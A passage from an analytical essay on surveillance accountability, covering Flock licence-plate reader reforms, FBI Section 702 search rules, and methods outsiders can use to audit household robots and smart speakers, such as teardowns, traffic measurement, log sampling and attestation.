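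The new default partly meets the demand to keep less data. Langley writes that when officers search without a full plate number, they do so within a week over 90% of the time. If so, three-quarters of a 30-day archive served less than 10% of those searches. Flock's new "Evidence Mode" can preserve the records that a longer investigation needs. If every agency adopted the new period, the archive would shrink from about 20 billion scans to under 5 billion.

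Deleting the data after seven days would have done little for Bakely, though, because her former boyfriend sometimes searched dozens of times a week and would have missed almost nothing. A short retention period protects people better against someone who becomes interested in them later or, as in the census case, against a change in the rules.

The other changes favour those who would regulate use, since they are based on the assumption that better enforcement can make use rules work. They are also an admission that voluntary enforcement didn't work. Langley said he had hoped local lawmakers would make the optional safeguards compulsory, "And they haven't." If a case code is required, the check happens before the search. An officer could still enter the number of a real but unrelated case, but that is a more deliberate lie than entering "inv", and a supervisor can disprove it by opening the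 file.

The offence filter gives Illinois a version of the setting it lacked in 2025. It would stop an officer who honestly enters "immigration", but it probably would not have stopped the Texas deputy if he had entered "missing person", which Flock maintains was the real reason for his search.

Several critics think the company is the wrong body to set the rules. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the case codes but said the law should require them. He also wants evidence that the detection software works before it replaces human auditors. Security Management, a trade magazine, notes that many of the changes depend on customers to enforce them. The Institute for Justice (2026) called the package "window dressing" and said understaffed auditors, like those in Norfolk, cannot review logs effectively. Fradella (2026), in *The Trouble with Flock Cameras is the Surveillance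 System's Architecture*, blames the system's design as well as some of its users.

The Institute for Justice wants judges to approve searches in advance. A warrant is also a use rule, since the cameras would still record everyone. It differs from a case code because someone outside the police decides, before the search, whether to allow it. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, objects that officers usually need plate information quickly and that waiting for a judge could delay a response to an active threat. An exception for emergencies would partly answer his objection, but it would also give officers a reason to call situations emergencies.

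### Since August

The mandatory features have not been in force long enough for anyone to measure their effect. Known cases have kept rising. The Institute for Justice's database held 170 incidents in late August, 57 of them in Georgia (Jarrett, 2026, *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*). It had grown by nearly two-thirds in just over three months, though much of that growth probably reflects more searching for misuse rather than more misuse. An agency-wide audit at one Georgia sheriff's office ended with seven employees fired or forced out (Gainesville Times, 2026, *New records reveal more about 7 Hall sheriff’s employees who left*).

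Audits don't always tell the public much. Little Rock, Arkansas, suspended three officers in October over their use of Flock, but the Institute for Justice's entries don't name the officers or say what they did. A department can discipline its staff without publishing its findings, and drivers in Little Rock still can't tell whether any of the three officers was following them.

In October a federal judge in Oklahoma became the first to rule that a Flock search had violated someone's Fourth Amendment right against unreasonable searches, according to the R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). In November the Institute for Justice asked a federal appeals court to hold that tracking people with plate readers counts as a search. If higher courts agree, police may need warrants even for searches that Flock's settings allow.

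### The FBI's searches under Section 702

Use rules have a more encouraging record in a secret programme. Section 702 of the US foreign intelligence law, which Congress passed in 2008, lets the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. The collection also includes messages that Americans send to those foreigners. FBI staff may search it for an American's name or email address only if the search is reasonably likely to produce foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

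For years they often broke that rule. A court opinion the government released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for people arrested at protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2021 the FBI changed its systems so that searches no longer included Section 702 data unless staff chose to include it. Staff also had to write a specific justification before seeing an American's messages, and a lawyer had to approve large batches of searches.

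The FBI's internal auditors found that 82% of searches followed the rules before these changes and 96% afterwards. The number of search terms relating to Americans fell from nearly 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year. It was 5,518 in the year to November 2024, by which time Congress had tightened the rules again. About 1.9 million of the terms in the first of those years came from one investigation of a cyberattack. Even so, the number of improper searches must have fallen much further than the error rate, mainly because staff searched far less. Nobody outside the FBI can say how many of the searches that staff stopped running would have been useful.

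In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the widespread improper searching had ended. But the review also described a filter in an FBI system that let staff pick out particular people's messages without anyone counting that as a search. A use rule enforced only when staff run a search can fail if engineers add another way to find the same data.

The FBI improved under pressure that few police departments face. A special court reviews the programme every year, and Justice Department lawyers inspect the searches. Even so, the default did not change until 13 years after the law passed.

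### How far the comparison holds for robots

Both records are about people who type queries, so they are a good guide to what might happen when a remote operator, data labeller or engineer opens a robot's recordings. The manufacturer could require a fault ticket before showing a video, lock out an employee who keeps returning to one home, and leave customers' video out of searches unless staff ask for it. Someone at the company would still have to read the log, and outsiders would find it harder to intervene. Journalists exposed several police officers because public records laws gave them access to search logs, and those laws don't generally apply to robot manufacturers.

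The comparison is much weaker when the machine uses the data by itself. A robot uses its camera images many times a second, and nobody enters a reason for each use. A training run can read a million clips in a single authorised job, so there are no searches at unusual hours for software to flag. Information-flow labels might work better than typed reasons in those cases, because a program can check a label every time the data is used, but neither police departments nor the FBI have tested that.

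Plate readers also depend on old data much more than most household robots do. Flock's customers pay to search records of past sightings, so deleting those records early removes part of the product. A robot vacuum that keeps its floor map can delete yesterday's pictures and clean the room just as well tomorrow.

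## What can an outsider check in a deployed system?

Public records laws don't help outsiders check a robot manufacturer's promises, but a researcher can buy the robot, take it apart and record what it sends. A regulator can also demand documents and enter the company's offices. It is generally easier to check what a robot perceives than how that information is used, because the buyer has the sensors at home while most of the use happens on the manufacturer's computers.

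### Opening the machine

An outsider can check a product's hardware by taking one copy apart, at the risk of breaking it. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes opening the chest of a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, and identifies its processor, memory and wireless module. The G1 also has a depth camera, lidar and two microphones. A teardown can disprove a claim that a robot has no microphone, but a robot without one could still pick up traces of speech with lidar.

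A teardown can also reveal a connection that other methods miss. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined a Hookii robot lawnmower with its own 4G modem. Monitoring the home Wi-Fi would have missed anything the mower sent over 4G, and the researchers found no documented way for the owner to turn the modem off.

A machine's parts show only what it could sense and send. To learn what it actually does, an auditor can copy and read its software and stored files, which is called firmware analysis. This is the most direct check on how long a machine keeps data on board. The mower's storage held more than 8.4 gigabytes, including camera images and a 3D map of the garden.

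Inspecting the software can be difficult. Unitree encrypted the configuration files of its G1 robot in two layers. Mayoral-Vilches broke the outer layer, since every G1 uses the same key for it, but did not break the inner one. The robot's main control program also blocked attempts to watch it run. These defences make sense as protection against thieves and hackers, but they also keep auditors out.

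Independent audits often depend on security flaws. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree models that gave an attacker complete control. Unitree said on 29 September 2025 that it had fixed most of the problems users had reported. Fixing such a flaw protects owners, but it can also prevent researchers from checking what the robot sends.

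AI has made this work faster. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used an AI agent, supervised by people, to find 38 security flaws in three consumer robots in about seven hours. They estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours, but the estimate comes from a firm that develops such tools. An outside human team got similar results on one of the robots in about five hours.

Even a complete copy of the software only shows what the robot could do on the day someone copied it. The next update may change what the robot can do, and nobody can read a neural network's weights the way a programmer reads code. Governments can avoid having to check products by excluding them. In July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), stopped authorising most new foreign-made models of mobile robot, regardless of what data they send.

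### What encrypted traffic gives away

An outsider can measure a device's network traffic with only the device and control of the router it connects to. Most devices encrypt their messages with TLS, which hides the content but not the destination, because routers need an address to deliver a message. Encryption also barely changes a message's length, and adding filler to disguise the length would waste bandwidth. The router's owner can therefore record each message's destination, time and size.

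An outsider can answer some questions about what a system perceives just by measuring how much data it sends. Video at 2 megabits a second adds up to 15 megabytes a minute, while a report on a robot's battery takes a few kilobytes. If a robot is supposed to process video on board but sends 15 megabytes a minute whenever someone enters the room, there is reason to ask its manufacturer whether it is transmitting the video.

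In 2020 Daniel Dubois and colleagues used network traffic in this way to test whether smart speakers record constantly. They played television programmes to the speakers, filmed the speakers' lights and measured what the speakers sent. The speakers activated by mistake roughly once an hour, but the team found no evidence of constant recording. The experiment was convincing because the team controlled what the speakers heard and had several independent signs of when a speaker was active.

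Organisations that use robots can run a simpler version. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, advises them to record a robot's normal traffic for different movements and types of remote control, so that they can spot unusual traffic. An office could compare what a robot sends from an empty corridor with what it sends from a meeting room.

Snoopers can use the same measurements. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robot security, cites studies in which traffic patterns revealed when a robot vacuum was cleaning and what routines its household followed. In other studies it cites, researchers recognised an industrial robot's movements from encrypted traffic. A manufacturer could prevent this by having the robot send a constant stream of data padded with filler, but that would also hide a secret video upload from the owner.

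Outsiders who measure traffic cannot see what happens after the data reach the first server. The address identifies a network, and often the company that runs it, but not the people or programs that use the data there. Sometimes outsiders learn who or what uses the data only through a security failure. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that Sammy Azdoufal, who had earlier found the DJI flaw, could access 13 million conversations with the company's robots.

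### Ten minutes with a Unitree G1

Mayoral-Vilches had control of the robot, so the G1 study could record messages that are already encrypted when they reach a router. For ten minutes on 9 September 2025, a probe recorded the messages as programs on the robot passed them to an encryption library.

The robot connected to two servers within five seconds of starting up, and reconnected automatically if the link failed. The study traced both servers to Chinese network infrastructure. Every 300 seconds the robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes on its battery, joint positions and temperatures, tilt, running programs, and processor and memory use. The researchers found no notice to the owner and no way to opt out.

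The study's summary says that the robot also sent audio, visual and spatial data, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The sample message in the study contains no such data. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), a shorter account of the work, says that the inspection was too limited to confirm the claim. The inspection showed only that the robot could send recordings, since its programs passed sound and video to one another and it had software for streaming video to a cloud service.

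The amount of data offers a further check. The study gives rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits a second for the two servers, fast enough for video. But it also says that the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to the other over the ten minutes, and

(187,378 + 27,301) × 8 bits ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 2,900 bits a second

A rate of 2,900 bits a second is several hundred times lower than the stated rates, which may describe short bursts. At 2,900 bits a second, the robot could not have streamed useful video to those servers and could have sent speech only after extreme compression.

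It could easily have sent a transcript, though, since ten minutes of conversation at 150 words a minute is 1,500 words, or roughly 9 kilobytes of text. Three status reports would come to about 14 kilobytes, so something else made up most of the traffic, perhaps messages that kept the connections open. These totals also leave out a separate connection between the G1's chat program and a third server. Measuring volume can rule out a secret video feed, but a robot could still secretly send its inferences, because a sentence describing a room takes up far less space than a picture of it.

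The study reliably shows that the robot reported on its own condition every five minutes without telling its owner. It doesn't support the comparison with a spying "trojan horse", at least for those ten minutes. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which sells security software for robots and so benefits if buyers are alarmed. But the study also calls the G1's security the most mature its author has seen in a commercial robot.

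### Smart speakers and advertising bids

When a company uses the data on its own servers, an outsider can still change what goes in and look for differences in what comes out. Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, did this with ten of Amazon's Echo speakers. Each speaker had its own Amazon account and internet address, and nine had a "persona", such as someone interested in fashion or pets. For each persona, the researchers installed 50 popular voice apps related to that interest and had a computer speak commands to them. The tenth speaker, the control, had no apps.

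The researchers first used a small router to record where each speaker's encrypted messages went. Of the 450 apps, 446 contacted Amazon and the other four failed to load. Thirty-one apps also contacted outside companies, some of which track listeners or sell audio advertising. Since nearly all the traffic went through Amazon, the router couldn't show whether Amazon then used the data for advertising or shared it with anyone.

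The researchers therefore visited popular websites while logged in to each account. Many websites auction their advertising space as a page loads, with the bids visible in the visitor's browser. Advertisers tend to bid more for people they know something about. The team collected bids six times after installing the apps and 25 times after using them. Installing the apps had no clear effect on the bids, but using them did. The table shows the bids after use, priced per thousand views.

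| Persona | Median bid | Mean bid | Significantly above the control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.030 | 0.153 | |
| Pets and animals | 0.156 | 0.223 | Yes |
| Religion and spirituality | 0.120 | 0.323 | Yes |
| Connected car | 0.099 | 0.267 | Yes |
| Dating | 0.099 | 0.198 | Yes |
| Navigation and trips | 0.099 | 0.255 | Yes |
| Fashion and style | 0.090 | 0.403 | Yes |
| Smart home | 0.071 | 0.218 | No |
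| Wine and beverages | 0.065 | 0.313 | No |
| Health and fitness | 0.057 | 0.310 | No |

According to the paper's summary, advertisers bid up to 30 times more for some personas. That figure compares the highest bids for the health persona with the average bid for the control, and the health persona's bids were not significantly higher overall. The typical bid for most personas was still two to five times the control's.

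The experiment has two weaknesses. Each persona had only one account, so the 25 rounds measured the same account repeatedly and did not show how much accounts differ by chance. The control speaker was also idle, and advertisers might pay more for any active user, whatever the user's interests. A second control that used apps on random subjects would have separated the effect of interests from the effect of activity.

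Iqbal and colleagues got more direct evidence from Amazon itself, which lets people request the data it holds on them. They made a request for every persona. For the fashion persona, Amazon's file listed fashion and beauty among the inferred interests. Amazon returned inferred interests for only three personas, and later left the file out for some accounts, even when the researchers asked again. A data request can therefore prove that a company drew an inference, but can't rule one out if the file is missing.

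The same method would suit some uses of robot and vehicle data. A tester could have two people drive identical cars, one gently and one harshly, and then ask insurers for a quote in each driver's name. It is harder to detect whether data has been used to train a model. In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues planted invented secrets in training text and measured how readily a model would reveal them. A tester could hang a poster with an invented slogan in front of a robot and later ask the manufacturer's models to complete it. This would work only if the model produces words or pictures and has memorised the slogan. Finding nothing in either test would prove little, because an insurer, for example, may wait a year before using the data.

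### Comparing the policy with the behaviour

Once researchers know where data go, they can compare the traffic with the company's public privacy policy. Iqbal and colleagues found that, of the 446 apps that contacted Amazon, ten named Amazon as a recipient in their policies, 136 used a vague phrase such as "third parties", 42 left Amazon out, and 258 had no usable policy.

A clear contradiction is valuable evidence, because American regulators can treat a false promise as deception. But companies can avoid contradictions by writing vague policies. A policy that mentions "external service providers" is consistent with almost any traffic, and a promise to use data only "to improve our services" allows almost any use.

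Failing to find a feature is even weaker evidence. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had their agent try 18 web addresses where owners of a window-cleaning robot might request or delete their data. It found nothing at any of them, but the company may still answer such requests by email.

A company may respond to published findings by changing its stated policy but not its practice. When researchers checked Amazon's Alexa pages, they found no mention of using data from people's use of the speakers to target advertisements. After the researchers released their findings, Amazon added a statement that it does use this data for that purpose.

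### How many log entries must an auditor read?

Access logs are the most direct evidence of how people use stored data, but an auditor needs the company's permission or a legal power to read them. Most logs are too long to read in full, so the auditor takes a random sample. If a fraction p of the entries is improper and the auditor reads n of them, the chance of finding at least one improper entry is

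1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 1 in 1,000 searches is improper. An auditor who reads 500 entries has a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one improper search, and would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance.

This assumes that the auditor can recognise an improper search from its entry, which is difficult when officers type one-word reasons. If only one improper entry in ten looks improper, the auditor is in effect looking for one entry in 10,000.

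| Entries read | Chance of a find if every improper entry looks improper | Chance if only one in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

An auditor who spends a minute on each entry needs 50 hours to check 3,000 entries and 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, to check 30,000. Requiring each entry to include a case number or fault ticket that a computer can check would make a larger share of improper entries recognizable, so it could save more labour than hiring extra auditors.

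A clean sample also doesn't show that the whole log is clean. If an auditor who would recognise any improper entry reads 500 and finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. In a log of 230,000 searches, like Norfolk's, nearly 1,400 could be improper.

Random samples are best for estimating how common misuse is, but software that looks for patterns, such as repeated searches for one person, is better at catching individuals. If an employee looked at one customer's home 40 times and the log had a million entries, a random sample of 3,000 entries would probably miss all 40, but the employee would stand out in a list of each employee's most frequent searches. Neither method finds uses that the system never logged, such as when FBI staff filtered messages in a way that didn't count as a search.

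### Inspections inside the firm

An inspector inside a company can examine databases and training sets that a robot's buyer could not reach. Under the GDPR, European regulators can demand access to a company's premises and equipment. For a household robot, an inspector could pick 100 clips at random from a training set and ask for the record that permitted the use of each one. It is harder to start with a clip that a robot uploaded, because the inspector would have to find every copy, including any on an engineer's laptop.

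Inspections also depend on what the company shows the inspector. After a 2012 settlement with the FTC, Facebook had to commission an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC judged the programme effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of its users. The lawyer Megan Gray pointed out in 2018 that such assessments may rest largely on a company's own statements about its controls. An inspector who chooses the samples and arrives without warning would be harder to mislead, but would still see only how the company operated during the visit.

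### Attestation, step by step

Attestation is a cryptographic proof that a particular piece of software is running on a particular machine. It lets an outsider check a company's server without entering the building. Apple built its Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, around this idea. The service handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Apple prepares a version of the server software and computes its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.
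2. Apple enters the fingerprint in a public log that it can add to but can't secretly edit, and publishes the software so that researchers can study it.
3. When a server starts, its security chip measures the software that is loading. The chip signs the result with a secret key that never leaves it, and ties the signature to an encryption key for that server.
4. The user's phone checks that the signature came from a genuine Apple chip and that the fingerprint appears in the public log.
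5. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed them can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The phone runs this check automatically before it sends any data, so a violation stops the transfer instead of appearing in an audit months later. Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025.

The phone checks only that the server runs a version of the software that Apple has published. If that version copied every request into a training set, the fingerprint would still match and the phone would still send the request. Someone would have to read the published software to find the copying. Apple makes this more likely by paying researchers who discover serious flaws, but most users will never know whether anyone has looked at the latest version.

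Attestation supports a promise to delete data much better than a promise to use it only for certain purposes. Apple says that its servers keep nothing after answering a request, and a skilled reader can check the software for instructions that store or send data. No particular instruction corresponds to "Use this only to help the owner". A company could make the second promise easier to check by including its table of purpose labels in the fingerprint, so that outsiders would notice if it added "train" to the permitted purposes for bedroom video. They would still have to trust that each program's stated purpose is correct.

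A neural network makes the problem worse. A fingerprint that covers the model's weights can prove that a robot runs the model an auditor tested, but nobody can tell from the weights when that model will mention tremor tablets in front of the neighbours.

The proof also depends on the hardware. In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret attestation keys from up-to-date Intel machines, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can sign false proofs. A robot is more exposed than a server in a guarded building because its owner can take it apart. Mayoral-Vilches lists known weaknesses in the start-up protection of the G1's main processor. If a robot can't control which software it starts, its proof of what it is running isn't reliable.

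Robots usually contain several computers, and attesting the main processor doesn't verify the software in a separate camera or in a modem like the mower's. A guest would also need a way to request proof from the robot, perhaps through a phone app, and some assurance that the answer came from the robot in the room and not from another robot that runs the approved software.

### What a robot would have to log

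A robot with a camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces about 2.6 million a day, and several programs may use each one. If every use were logged, an auditor would have to search through a huge number of records of routine tasks such as avoiding chairs. Logging only when data leave the robot, reach a person or have their permitted uses changed would be more practical. If the software uses information-flow labels, it already checks most of these events and could log each one.

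| Event | What to record | What an auditor could check | What the entry might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Time, size, destination, label, stated purpose | Whether the label allowed that purpose | When the household was active, and at what |
| Remote viewing | Employee, fault ticket, start and end | Whether the ticket was real and the viewing stopped with the repair | When the robot needed help at home |
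| Exception to a label | What kind of information it released, and how much | Whether small releases are adding up | Perhaps a routine |
| New software or labels | Old and new fingerprints, who approved the change | Whether the permitted uses have grown | Almost nothing |
| Deletion | Batch, date due, date deleted | Whether it happened on time | How much the robot recorded |
| Training | Clips used, their labels, model version | Whether every label included "train" | Which homes supplied video |

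Entries about training and employees' access would have to come from the manufacturer's servers, because the robot can't observe what happens there.

An owner can compare the sizes in the robot's log with the traffic their router measures. If the router counts 40 megabytes going to the manufacturer and the log lists only five, the robot has sent something it didn't record. This would catch a large omission, such as hidden video, but not a missing line of text.

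A log this detailed also records life in the home. If the medicine robot logs an upload labelled "fetch" at eight, noon, four and eight every day, anyone who reads the log can guess at a prescription, even if the robot has deleted every picture and encrypted its movement data. Recording only the date would hide the schedule, but an auditor could not tell whether an employee watched the kitchen during a repair or at midnight.

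The log also has to last longer than the data it describes, because people may discover misuse long afterwards, as they did in Georgia. So a manufacturer that deletes video within a day may need to keep, for several years, a record of who saw it.

Cryptography can reduce this conflict. The robot could keep the detailed log itself and send an outside body a fingerprint of it each night. If anyone later changed or removed an entry, the log would no longer match its fingerprint. An auditor could choose entries at random and ask the robot to reveal only those, with proof that they belonged to the original log. Taking three entries from each of 1,000 homes would give the auditor 3,000 entries while exposing very little about any one household. This sample would show how common violations are across the fleet, but would probably miss an employee who was watching a single home. A fingerprint also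 can't show that an entry was true when the robot wrote it.

For an auditor, the most useful log of a software agent's activity would contain every screenshot the agent took, including every email that was open at the time. A log that exposed less would record which tool the agent used, who received the data, which labels applied and a fingerprint of the content. If someone complained about a message, they could produce it and the auditor could confirm that it matched the fingerprint. The agent would have to mix a secret random number into each fingerprint, because otherwise anyone who had the log could compute the fingerprints of a few hundred common diagnoses and see which one matched.

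Someone also has to hold the key to the detailed log. If the manufacturer holds it, the household must trust the same company it is using the log to check. Giving the key to the owner avoids this problem if the owner lives alone, but a nanny who suspects her employer of replaying the day's video would have to ask that employer for the evidence. She would need a right to see the entries about remote viewing on the days she worked, but not the family's other entries.
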